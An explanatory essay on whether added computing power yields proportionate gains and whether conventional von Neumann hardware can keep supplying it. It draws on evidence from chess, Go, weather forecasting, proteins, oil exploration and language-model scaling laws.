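# Does more computing power bring proportionate gains, and can conventional computers keep supplying it?

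## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs or can perform per second. The compute that the American weather agency NOAA uses for forecasting rose nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017 (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). Computer scientists, economists and AI forecasters disagree about how much each further increase helps and whether the increases can continue.

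Two claims recur in that argument. The diminishing-returns claim is that each added unit of compute yields less practical benefit than the one before. The hardware-limit claim is that computers with separate memory and processors face physical limits that adding transistors (the tiny switches on a chip) will not remove.

Both claims matter to debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers approaches AGI from what he calls "the physical reality of computation". In the online discussion *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, one participant cites scaling laws and observes that performance rises far more slowly than model size. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict an AI model's error from the compute, data and parameters used to train it.

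### Either claim can be true alone

Thompson and colleagues give a simplified example of a chess program that looks ahead through every possible line of play, with ten possible moves at each turn. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, takes 10,000 evaluations, and looking six ahead takes a million. Each further move therefore takes ten times as much compute as the last, and faster chips would not change that ratio. Even if hardware improved forever and the program could look further ahead every few years, the return on each unit of compute would shrink towards nothing.

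If chip makers never improved on this year's best chip, a film studio that renders each frame separately could still buy twice as many machines and render twice as many frames a night. Its returns would stay proportionate, but it would no longer benefit from falling prices, so doubling its output would cost twice as much in any year.

Diminishing returns and an end to falling compute prices would be much worse together than either would be alone. If returns diminish but compute keeps getting cheaper, buyers can keep multiplying their compute and improvement can stay steady. If the price also stops falling, Thompson and colleagues argue, the cost of progress rises in proportion to the compute it needs, and further gains become "economically unappetizing". An argument that depends on both claims fails if either is false, which is a good reason to judge them separately.

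### Three shapes of return

Researchers usually count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions, multiplications and the like on numbers with a fractional part. "Compute" can mean either the total number of operations or the number per second. A machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second performs 10<sup>18</sup> in 1,000 seconds. Spending is a poor measure of either, because the number of operations a dollar buys has grown exponentially. Thompson and colleagues criticise most earlier studies of information technology for measuring what firms spent rather than the computing capacity they bought.

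The marginal return on compute is the extra benefit from one more unit of it. Elasticity is the percentage change in a result for a one per cent change in compute. An elasticity of 1 means proportionate gains, and anything below 1 means sublinear gains. The table compares three curves that all start from a benefit of 1.

| Compute (C) | Linear: C | Power law: C<sup>0.5</sup> | Logarithmic: 1 + log<sub>10</sub> C |
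|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 4 |

With linear returns, the thousandth unit of compute adds as much benefit as the first. In a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the benefit by another fixed factor. Here, every tenfold increase in compute brings about 3.2 times the benefit. The exponent is the elasticity, which stays the same along the whole curve. Linear returns are a power law with an exponent of 1. Logarithmic returns grow far more slowly, because each tenfold increase in compute adds only the same fixed amount of benefit. Their elasticity falls as the benefit grows, from 0.43 in the first row to 0.11 in the last.

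Charts of computing progress often obscure this because their horizontal axis is usually logarithmic. Equal distances along it represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000. On such an axis, the table's logarithmic column forms a straight line, which looks like steady returns. But the first step took 9 units of compute and the last took 900 for the same gain, so each unit in the last step contributed a hundredth as much as a unit in the first. A power law forms a straight line only when the vertical axis is logarithmic too, and the slope of that line is the elasticity.

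Economists typically assume a power law. Thompson and colleagues start from a standard production function, a formula for how inputs become output:

Y = A · L<sup>α</sup> · K<sup>β</sup> · IT<sup>γ</sup>

Y is output, L is labour, K is ordinary capital and IT is computing capital. A covers everything else that raises output, including algorithmic efficiency, which is the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The exponents lie between 0 and 1, so each input has diminishing returns when the others are held constant.

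Despite diminishing returns of this kind, output can still grow exponentially if compute does. If compute doubles every two years and γ is 0.5, output doubles every four. With logarithmic returns, the same growth in compute adds only a fixed amount to output every two years. Thompson and colleagues report this pattern in the fields they studied. They also write that growth in compute "more than" overcomes decreasing returns whenever the product of the growth rate and the exponent is positive. Any growth in compute with any positive exponent meets this condition. Meeting it shows that output keeps rising, but doesn't show whether the last unit of compute was worth its price.

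### A better system or more copies

The shape of the curve depends on whether the buyer uses more compute to make one system better or to run more copies of the same system.

Weather forecasters can use more computing power to increase a model's resolution or to run the model more times. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how conditions in each box affect its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of each box gives eight times as many boxes, so Thompson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of resolution takes eight times the compute. Resolution therefore grows as the cube root of compute, which is a power law with an exponent of one third. Forecasters can also run an ensemble, which means running the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the outcomes vary. This can easily multiply the compute by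 50 to 100.

A forecasting centre with 64 times its present compute could make its model's boxes four times finer, or it could run 64 copies of the model it already has. If the copies' errors were random and independent, averaging the forecasts would reduce the random error by a factor of eight, the square root of 64, as in the power-law column of the table. But averaging would not remove errors that all the copies share, such as those caused by boxes too coarse to represent a mountain range.

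Running more copies of a system helps most when each copy has its own task. A thousand copies of a mediocre chess program can play a thousand opponents at once, and the return is linear as long as there are enough opponents, but the copies still will not beat a grandmaster. Evidence that improving a system takes ever more compute therefore does not show that getting more work from it does too. A business with many separate, routine tasks may care only about how much work gets done.

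In AI, the distinction is roughly between training, which sets a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. It is only rough because a developer can also use extra inference on a single question to try to get a better answer. Another participant in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argued that an AGI no cleverer than the cleverest human would still be transformative if it ran a thousand times faster. This argument is about quantity of work, so sublinear returns to model quality do not rebut it, but a shortage of tasks that fast thinking alone can finish might.

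### From compute to value

People want utility, or usefulness, from compute, but nobody can measure it directly, so researchers measure proxies. Compute produces a score on a test, the score reflects an ability to complete tasks, and completed tasks have economic value. The curve of gains against compute can change shape at each of these steps.

In chess, the gains from more compute look different depending on the score used. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. Thompson and colleagues find that ten times the compute goes with about 242 more Elo points, so the rating rises with the logarithm of compute. Under the standard Elo formula, however, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so 242 more points multiply the odds against a fixed opponent by about four. The odds therefore follow a power law in compute, with an exponent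 of about 0.6.

The share of points won, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, gives a third curve. A program that starts level with its opponent takes 50 per cent of the points, then 80 after one tenfold increase in compute, 94 after two and 98.5 after three. For the same programs and the same compute, returns are logarithmic, follow a power law or are nearly exhausted, depending on which column one reads. Anyone who calls returns logarithmic therefore has to say which quantity they mean and why it is the one that matters.

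Economic value doesn't rise in proportion to task performance either. Thompson and colleagues give the rating of a leading chess program in 2021 as 3547, against 2882 for the best human rating ever. Another 200 points would make no difference to a human opponent, who already loses.

Oil drilling is closer to the opposite case. Computer models of underground rock help companies avoid dry wells, and each one avoided saves roughly the cost of drilling it. Thompson and colleagues put that cost at $4.9 million to $8.3 million on land and an average of $650 million offshore. One more success in every hundred wells is therefore worth about a hundred times as much offshore as on land, even though the score improves by the same amount.

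Weather forecasting illustrates each step from computing power to resolution, accuracy and economic value. Resolution rises with the cube root of compute. The error in temperature forecasts three days ahead falls by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit for each tenfold increase in compute, which is a logarithmic return. A farmer deciding whether to harvest before a frost gains a great deal from that third of a degree if the forecast is close to freezing, and nothing otherwise. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the American economy. That figure is an average, based on the value of having forecasts at all, while the dispute about diminishing returns is over the marginal value of the next third of a degree.

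### The conventional computer and Moore's law

The hardware-limit claim concerns a particular design, the von Neumann architecture, in which a processor fetches both instructions and data from a separate memory. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, set out a machine of this kind in 1946. They reasoned that if instructions were written as numbers, one memory could hold both the program and the data. In modern terms, such a machine works through a cycle:

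1. Fetch: the control unit reads the next instruction from memory.
2. Decode: it works out which operation the instruction calls for and where the data sits.
3. Compute: the data moves from memory to the arithmetic unit, which performs the operation.
4. Store: the result goes back to memory.

The control unit then moves from place n in memory to place n + 1 and starts again, unless an instruction sends it somewhere else. Not every instruction needs every step. To add two numbers, a very simple machine might use three instructions: bring in the first number, add the second, and write back the sum. Each instruction must be fetched from memory and then moves one number between memory and processor, so the addition takes six trips.

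The computer scientist John Backus named this connection the "von Neumann bottleneck" in a 1977 lecture, which Wordyard's *backus liberated* (2007) quotes. He pictured it as a tube that carries a single word, or fixed-length chunk of data, at a time. Burks and colleagues, who invented the design, wanted memory to deliver a word in 5 to 50 microseconds, less than the 100 or so they allowed for a multiplication. They doubted that a very large memory could ever be that fast, so they proposed a small, fast one backed by larger, slower ones. The memory wall, the gap that opens when processors gain speed faster than memory can supply them with data, is the reverse of their plan for memory to be faster than multiplication.

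Two measures show how much the connection between memory and processor limits a machine. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between them per second. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a real program achieves. A processor that spends most of its time waiting for data has low utilisation, and extra arithmetic circuits will not raise it.

Moore's law is a claim about the number of transistors on a chip, so it does not settle the matter. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that the cost per component was then lowest on a chip with 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. His evidence was a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he predicted that the rate would slow to a doubling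 every two years by the end of the decade (quoted by WikiChip).

In the 1965 article, Moore mentioned speed only separately, when discussing heat, where he noted that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area. He also suggested that future machines might distribute their memory throughout the machine instead of keeping it in one central unit. More transistors could therefore be used to arrange the computer differently as well as to build a bigger processor.

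People came to treat Moore's law as a law of speed because for decades processors got faster as transistors shrank. Smaller transistors switch faster, as Gropp explains in *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, but faster circuits accounted for only part of the gain. Horowitz (2014) reports that the basic circuits of processors had become 100 times faster since the mid-1980s, while programs on a single processor ran over 3,000 times faster, which leaves a factof about 30 from other sources. Gropp puts the practical limit on clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, at around 4 billion since 2006, even though transistors kept shrinking. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) recounts that the obstacle was power, and that chip makers responded by putting several lower-power processors on each chip. A second processor speeds up a program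 only if the program's work can be divided between them.

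## Evidence from chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues wanted to know how much more powerful computers have improved results in practice. They picked chess and Go because people had long used both games to compare machines with human experts. They picked weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration for their economic importance. For each field they gathered records of how well systems performed and how much compute they used, then fitted a line of this form:

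result = a + b · log<sub>10</sub>(compute)

The slope b is the gain from ten times as much compute. The table also gives R-squared, the share of the variation in results that the line accounts for.

| Field | Result | Observations | Gain from 10 times the compute | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 0.88 |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 0.49 |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 0.94 |
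| Proteins | Match with the true structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 0.87 |
| Oil | BP's drilling success rate, detrended | 33 | 43 percentage points | 0.85 |

For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the gain was between 0.30 and 0.36 degrees and R-squared was between 0.73 and 0.92. The equation assumes logarithmic returns, so a high R-squared means that this shape fits well, but another shape might fit just as well.

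### Where the numbers came from

The chess records start with Alex Bernstein's program of 1957, which ran on an IBM 704 mainframe, and end with Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people. By then the best programs were stronger than any human, so later ratings come from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. The slope is close to the 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in speed that IBM's engineers expected when they planned Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov.

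Thompson and colleagues measured compute in chess by the number of positions a program examined per second, which grew about 100-million-fold. This measure understates the compute used by programs that spend more arithmetic on judging each position, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero from 2017, because they examine fewer positions per second.

Few compute figures exist for early Go programs, so the Go data start in 1990. Thompson and colleagues inferred each program's rating from the rank of its human opponents and the number of handicap stones, which give the weaker player a head start.

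The weather evidence comes from NOAA's records of errors in its forecasts of high and low temperatures. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Compute here means the capacity of NOAA's whole computing system, not the operations in a single forecast.

Proteins are chains of small units that fold into three-dimensional shapes, which determine what they can bind to. In a recurring competition called CASP, modellers predict protein shapes and the organisers compare the predictions with structures measured in laboratories. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the competition but could work out the compute used for only five models. Two of these were AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, and the AlphaFold 1 figure is an estimate, set at four times the compute of another model. Compute means total operations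 for proteins, but operations per second in the other four fields.

Oil companies send waves into the ground and use the reflections to map the layers of rock. Thompson and colleagues compared BP's compute, which grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, with its success in exploratory offshore wells. Companies drill the easy sites first, so success gets harder over time. Thompson and colleagues allowed for this by removing the time trend before fitting the line, hence "detrended" in the table.

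### Why each improvement takes more compute than the last

In a game with b possible moves at each turn, a program that can examine C positions can search only log C / log b moves ahead, because each further move multiplies the number of positions by b. If each extra move of depth adds about the same number of Elo points, the rating also grows with the logarithm of compute.

Branching alone doesn't explain the measured slopes, though. After each player has moved once, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000, or about 20 choices per move in chess and 360 in Go. If programs examined every line, ten times the compute would let them search about 0.8 of a move deeper in chess but only 0.4 in Go, yet the Elo gains are almost identical in the two games.

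Go programs handled the larger tree by searching only part of it. Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers introduced in 2006, samples lines of play and concentrates on the promising ones. The larger tree still required more computing power. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much to beat the champion Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov.

Halving the size of a weather model's boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute, because there are eight times as many boxes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016, a factor of 23. If their height had shrunk by the same factor, the same forecast would have needed about 12,700 times as much compute. Finer boxes usually require shorter time steps too, which adds still more compute.

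Smaller boxes also improve the forecast only modestly. Thompson and colleagues fitted a power law to NOAA's data and found that the error in three-day forecasts fell by about 8 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. If NOAA had used all its extra compute to make the boxes smaller, each halving of their size would have reduced the error by only about 7 per cent.

In the late 1970s, computers were too weak to solve the full wave equations for complex models, so oil companies pieced together two-dimensional slices of the ground. By 1982 they could model the ground in three dimensions. Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of 70 per cent for wells drilled with three-dimensional methods and 30 to 35 per cent without them. A smooth curve describes this kind of gain poorly, because it comes from crossing a threshold where a new kind of calculation becomes possible.

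### What a degree or 242 Elo points amounts to

Each tenfold increase in compute improves the forecast by a third of a degree, so a one-degree improvement takes three such increases, or 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times the compute. NOAA's compute grew by about 50 per cent a year, so a thousandfold increase took about 17 years.

Cutting the error by another degree might take much more computing power than the last degree did. From an error of 3.0 degrees, the logarithmic line predicts 2.0 after another thousandfold increase in compute. The power law predicts about 2.35 after the same increase, and reaches 2.0 only with roughly 90,000 times the compute. The two curves fit the past almost equally well, with R-squared values of 0.94 and 0.92, so we can't tell from NOAA's data which will better predict future errors. The logarithmic line must fail eventually, because it reaches zero error after about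 a billionfold increase and nobody can forecast a chaotic atmosphere perfectly.

The apparent size of the chess gain depends even more on the choice of scale. A 242-point lead means scoring about 80 per cent against the earlier program instead of 50, but it would raise a rating of 3,305 by only 7 per cent, to 3,547.

Thompson and colleagues also report elasticities of 0.05 for chess and Go, 0.04 for proteins, 0.11 for oil and 0.02 to 0.04 for weather. They contrast these with 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output. An elasticity of 0.05 means that doubling performance takes about a million times the compute. This calculation makes sense for weather, because an error of zero degrees has a clear meaning, but Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no predicted game result, yet it would lower the elasticity. The figure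 of 0.05 for chess and Go therefore depends partly on where the scale starts.

### How well the estimates hold up

The protein estimate is based on five observations. Its standard error is about 1.5 points, and the small sample widens the 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from about 2 to 11 points.

I would trust the oil estimate least, if only because of its arithmetic.

Thompson and colleagues had meant to study four companies. They dropped ExxonMobil and Total because they had too few data points, and Chevron because its recorded success rate jumped between 0 and 100 per cent from year to year. That left BP, whose compute rose so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of its compute. This makes it hard to separate the effect of compute (up 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase) from that of harder sites (down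 14 points each year). Taken literally, the two figures imply that between 1999 and 2020 compute added more than 200 points to BP's success rate and harder sites took away nearly 300, although the rate can only vary between 0 and 100 per cent. The R-squared of 0.85 also applies only to the variation left after the trend was removed.

In Go, compute accounts for 49 per cent of the variation in programs' ratings. A power law fits better, with an R-squared of 0.63, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the first describes ratings and the second describes their logarithms.

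Even a high R-squared does not show that compute caused the improvement. Compute and performance both rose for decades, but programs also got better over the same years, so the effect attributed to compute in the fitted line includes any gains from better programming. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer, with far less computing power than Deep Blue had.

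Their evidence that more computing power caused the gains is mainly engineering tests and spending. NOAA can run a one-hour calculation for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast, and the results help decide whether it gets the money for one. Owners of these systems have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, and probably wouldn't have done so without expecting a benefit. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson adds that NOAA's performance jumped when it installed bigger computers.

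This is good evidence that more compute helps, but weaker evidence of how much it helps. Thompson also says in the interview that users must constantly redesign their algorithms to exploit 10 or 100 times more power, so the slopes reflect the combined effect of more compute and redesigned algorithms. The spending argument doesn't apply to the later chess data, because the cost of chess systems peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and then fell.

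An appendix to the study applies a stricter test, comparing the change in compute between successive observations with the change in performance. This guards against inferring a link between two series just because both rise. The gain from ten times the compute drops to 93 Elo points in chess, 22 percentage points in oil and 0.21 degrees in three-day forecasts. In chess the fitted line now explains only 3 per cent of the variation, and forecasts four to seven days ahead show no statistically significant gain. Go holds up better, at 209 points. Thompson and colleagues note that the test may be too strict, because programmers need time to make full use of new hardware.

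Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, compared 159 climate models from five generations and estimated that error fell by 13.5 per cent with each doubling of compute. At that rate, halving the error takes about 28 times the compute. This is a much better return than NOAA's, but it varies greatly with the quantity being predicted. Between the first generation and the latest, the error for surface air temperature fell 2.7-fold, while the error for precipitation fell by only 7 per cent. Colfescu and colleagues warn that their rate also includes the effect of better science, which cannot be separated from the effect of compute in the data.

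### How machine learning broke with the old curves

Rosetta@home, a University of Washington project that runs on volunteers' computers, shows how compute affects protein prediction when the method stays the same. Its team calculated more and more candidate structures for each protein. According to the regression table in Thompson and colleagues' appendix, ten times the compute raised the score by 0.3 points out of 100 on the hardest proteins and by 0.8 on those of medium difficulty. (The paper's text instead gives gains of 3 to 8 per cent.) Compute accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation because nothing else changed, so a high share of variation explained does not imply a large gain.

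The line through the five CASP models is more than twenty times as steep as Rosetta@home's line for hard proteins. Much of the difference probably comes from new methods, especially the deep learning behind AlphaFold, which learns from known structures. Thompson told MIT News that compute predicts AlphaFold's improvements well, but the Rosetta@home results suggest that the same compute would have achieved far less with the older method. AlphaFold's developers also need to train it only once, so the training compute per structure falls as people predict more structures with it.

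A physics-based weather model calculates each step of a forecast from equations for the motion and heat of the air. A machine-learned model learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours, then applies this repeatedly to forecast further ahead. ECMWF began running such a model, AIFS, alongside its physics model in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast and outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent.

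NOAA deployed its own AI weather model, AIGFS, in December 2025. A 16-day forecast takes 0.3 per cent of the computing resources that NOAA's physics model needs, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). On NOAA's earlier trend between computing power and forecast error, a cut of that size would add about 0.8 degrees to the three-day error. Instead, AIGFS's forecasts are comparable to the physics model's overall and better for many large-scale features.

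Some of ECMWF's saving comes from a coarser grid. AIFS's grid points are 28 kilometres apart and the physics model's are 9 kilometres apart. By the rule that halving the grid spacing takes eight times the compute, a physics model as coarse as AIFS would need about a thirtieth of its current compute. The change of method accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 30. AIFS also depends on the physics system for its starting conditions, which combine an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations.

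The savings per forecast leave out training. Colfescu and colleagues estimated that training took about 2,900 kilowatt-hours for the GraphCast model and 62,000 for Pangu-Weather. For a model that makes four forecasts a day for a year, training accounts for more than 99 per cent of the energy. Colfescu and colleagues reconstructed these figures from published hardware and running times, because none of the weather systems they assessed had published measurements of the energy a forecast uses. Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* that, even with training included, machine-learned models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics model over a year. Their conclusion applies to low-resolution forecasts.

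Some weather models take far more computing to train than others. FCN3, a large model, took 78 hours on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for the first of its three training stages, according to *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026). The ensemble model in *Sonny-ENS* (2026) took the equivalent of 1.4 days on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, while two other ensembles took 22.5 and 29.5 days.

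Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that AI models that give a range of possible outcomes beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on record-breaking heat in every region and at every forecast length they considered. Several earlier studies had found that physics models were still better at predicting extremes, which are often the forecasts that matter most. Wessel and colleagues argue that those studies compared single forecasts that estimated different quantities. Their result doesn't settle whether AI models are also better at predicting storms or floods.

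Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five machine-learning models under the same conditions and found that error followed a power law. For the best of them, Aurora, ten times as much training data cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and so the typical error by a factor of about 1.8. Passing ten times the data through the same model takes about ten times the compute, so this return is far higher than the 8 per cent that NOAA got from a tenfold increase. But the two aren't directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues measured forecasts six hours ahead and NOAA's figure is for three days ahead.

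Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, found signs that this curve flattens. They fitted a scaling law to training runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations and used it to predict the error of two larger runs, of 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> and 2.25 × 10<sup>21</sup>. In both, the error seemed to level off before falling to the predicted value. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the amount and resolution of the data may be the limit. Their record of past weather holds about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022, and once a model has been trained on all those set aside for training, more compute can only be used to repeat them.

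## Diminishing returns in AI training and inference

The best-known scaling laws describe language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a stage called pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. At each point, the model gives every possible token a probability. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 means the right token typically got a probability of about 1 in 20. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

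### The training scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along a power law as compute, data or the number of parameters grows. Scaling laws for compute have this general form:

error = floor + A × compute<sup>−α</sup>

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. It exists because nobody can always guess the next word of a sentence. The error above the floor is called the reducible error. A is the reducible error when compute equals one unit, so it depends on the training method and the choice of unit. The exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly the reducible error shrinks as compute grows.

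Kaplan and colleagues' law for compute had no floor and an exponent of 0.05. To halve the reducible error, a developer must multiply compute by a factor k for which k<sup>−0.05</sup> = ½, so k is 2<sup>1/0.05</sup>, or 2<sup>20</sup>, which is about a million. Data and parameters had slightly larger exponents, so halving the error took about 2,000 times the data (2<sup>11</sup>) or 8,000 times the parameters (2<sup>13</sup>), provided that nothing else limited the model's performance.

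Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, fitted a different law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, with a floor of 1.69 and separate terms for parameters and data. If a developer divides compute optimally between the two, their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible error, so halving that error takes about 100 times the compute.

| Compute multiplied by | Reducible error left if α = 0.05 | Reducible error left if α = 0.15 |
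|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 71% |
| 100 | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 13% |

The larger exponent applies only to the reducible part of the loss, so it makes the gains from extra compute look larger than they are. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla had a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 was reducible. A hundred times the compute would halve that 0.25, lowering the total loss by about 6 per cent.

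Each of these laws describes one method of training at different sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues got a lower loss from the same compute by training a smaller model on more text, and nobody could have predicted that gain by extending the earlier curve.

### Ord's case that the returns are poor

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people have drawn the wrong lesson from these laws. He accepts that they are smooth and long-lasting, but calls them "a proof of poor but predictable scaling, rather than impressive scaling". OpenAI's 2020 charts use logarithmic scales on both axes, and the software cropped them so that the line runs from corner to corner, which would make any power law look equally steep. In the compute chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold.

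Ord treats the reciprocal of the loss as a measure of accuracy. By this measure, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it takes grow as a fixed power, but they rarely have powers above 3 in mind. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ord said that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times as much compute. He said that halving it again would take another millionfold increase, and that a further halving would probably be out of reach.

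He sees the same pattern in OpenAI's products. GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each new model used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. In most other fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would worry if the next improvement needed 70 times as much again.

The laws nevertheless impressed people such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Ord attributes this to how much spending could still grow. A large company could afford a training run thousands of times bigger than any before it, and the possible reward, a system that could replace much human labour, might justify the price. Progress per year can therefore be fast even if progress per unit of compute is poor, as long as spending keeps multiplying.

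Kaplan and colleagues' law does imply that halving the loss takes a million times the compute, but the size of that gain depends on the scale used to measure it, as with Elo ratings. Loss is logarithmic, so when it falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability of the right token rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. The probability increases twentyfold rather than doubling, but that is still a small gain for a million times the compute.

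Ord also considers Hoffmann and colleagues' results worse than the earlier ones, because their curve bends away from a straight line even when both axes are logarithmic. A floor on the error would produce that bend, because the total error falls more and more slowly as it nears the floor, even if the reducible part keeps following its power law. Whether their law is more or less encouraging than Kaplan and colleagues' therefore depends on whether one measures the total error or only the reducible part.

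### The straight lines in OpenAI's o1 chart

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The announcement included two plots of accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics contest for very strong high-school students. One showed accuracy against the compute used in training, and the other showed it against the compute used to answer. In both, the points lay close to a rising straight line.

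The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so these straight lines show logarithmic returns. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warns that many readers mistook the lines for healthy, steady progress. Charts of Moore's law usually put the logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, which makes exponential growth look merely steady.

OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts. Ord (2025) works out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each axis covers a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with more inference compute, and from about 33 to 66 per cent with more training compute. A tenfold increase in inference compute therefore added about 30 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in training compute added about 16.

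Neither line can stay straight for long, because accuracy cannot pass 100 per cent. Critics can fairly object that some of the flattening comes from the test rather than the model. Ord agrees that the full curve must be S-shaped, but argues that "logarithmic" is still a good summary because most of the gain, from about 20 to 80 per cent, comes in the nearly straight part.

The objection is stronger if one converts accuracy into odds. An accuracy of 20 per cent means odds of one to four, and 80 per cent means four to one. A hundredfold increase in inference compute therefore multiplied the odds of a right answer by 16, or by four for each tenfold increase, about the same return as in chess. That return is still sublinear. If it continued, the score would level off as it approached 100 per cent, but each tenfold increase in compute would still cut the number of mistakes per right answer to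 a quarter.

### Ways to spend more compute on an answer

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let the model reason for longer. The model has to run again for every token it writes, so ten times as many tokens take roughly ten times the compute. With the extra tokens, it can divide a problem into steps, check its work or abandon an approach that has failed.

Developers can also ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

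1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If p is 1 per cent, the chance of success is about 10 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred, and success is almost certain with a thousand. The chance of solving a single problem therefore rises steeply, but a test contains problems of very different difficulty. If some take ten attempts, others a thousand and others a hundred thousand, the model solves more of them with each tenfold increase in attempts, and the average score rises slowly when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic scale. Ord cites *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown and colleagues (2024) ran models up to thousands of times per problem on tests of mathematics and programming. On this scale, scores typically rose in a nearly straight line between about 20 and 80 per cent.

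Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. This is easy for a program that a computer can test, but hard for an essay or a business plan.

A search generates many candidate answers and checks them automatically. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test of visual puzzles, describes a search by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and checked each program against the puzzle's worked examples. He scored 43 per cent, and accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs. ARC Prize notes that any brute-force search produces a similar curve, and that brute force without AI can solve at least half of the puzzles.

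A straight line on such a chart therefore doesn't show whether a model reasons well or just tries many possibilities. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but says OpenAI published too little to confirm it. He also complains that OpenAI never compared o1 with its successor o3 at equal compute. On ARC-AGI, o3's highest-compute setting used over 1,000 times as much compute as o1's lowest.

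He would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau. Alpha-beta pruning gives chess programs a steeper line. It lets a program skip sequences of moves that cannot affect its choice, which halves the exponent in the compute needed to search, so the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same compute. Human experts have a steeper line too. When METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave them and language models the same machine-learning research tasks, the experts' scores rose faster with more time than the models' did.

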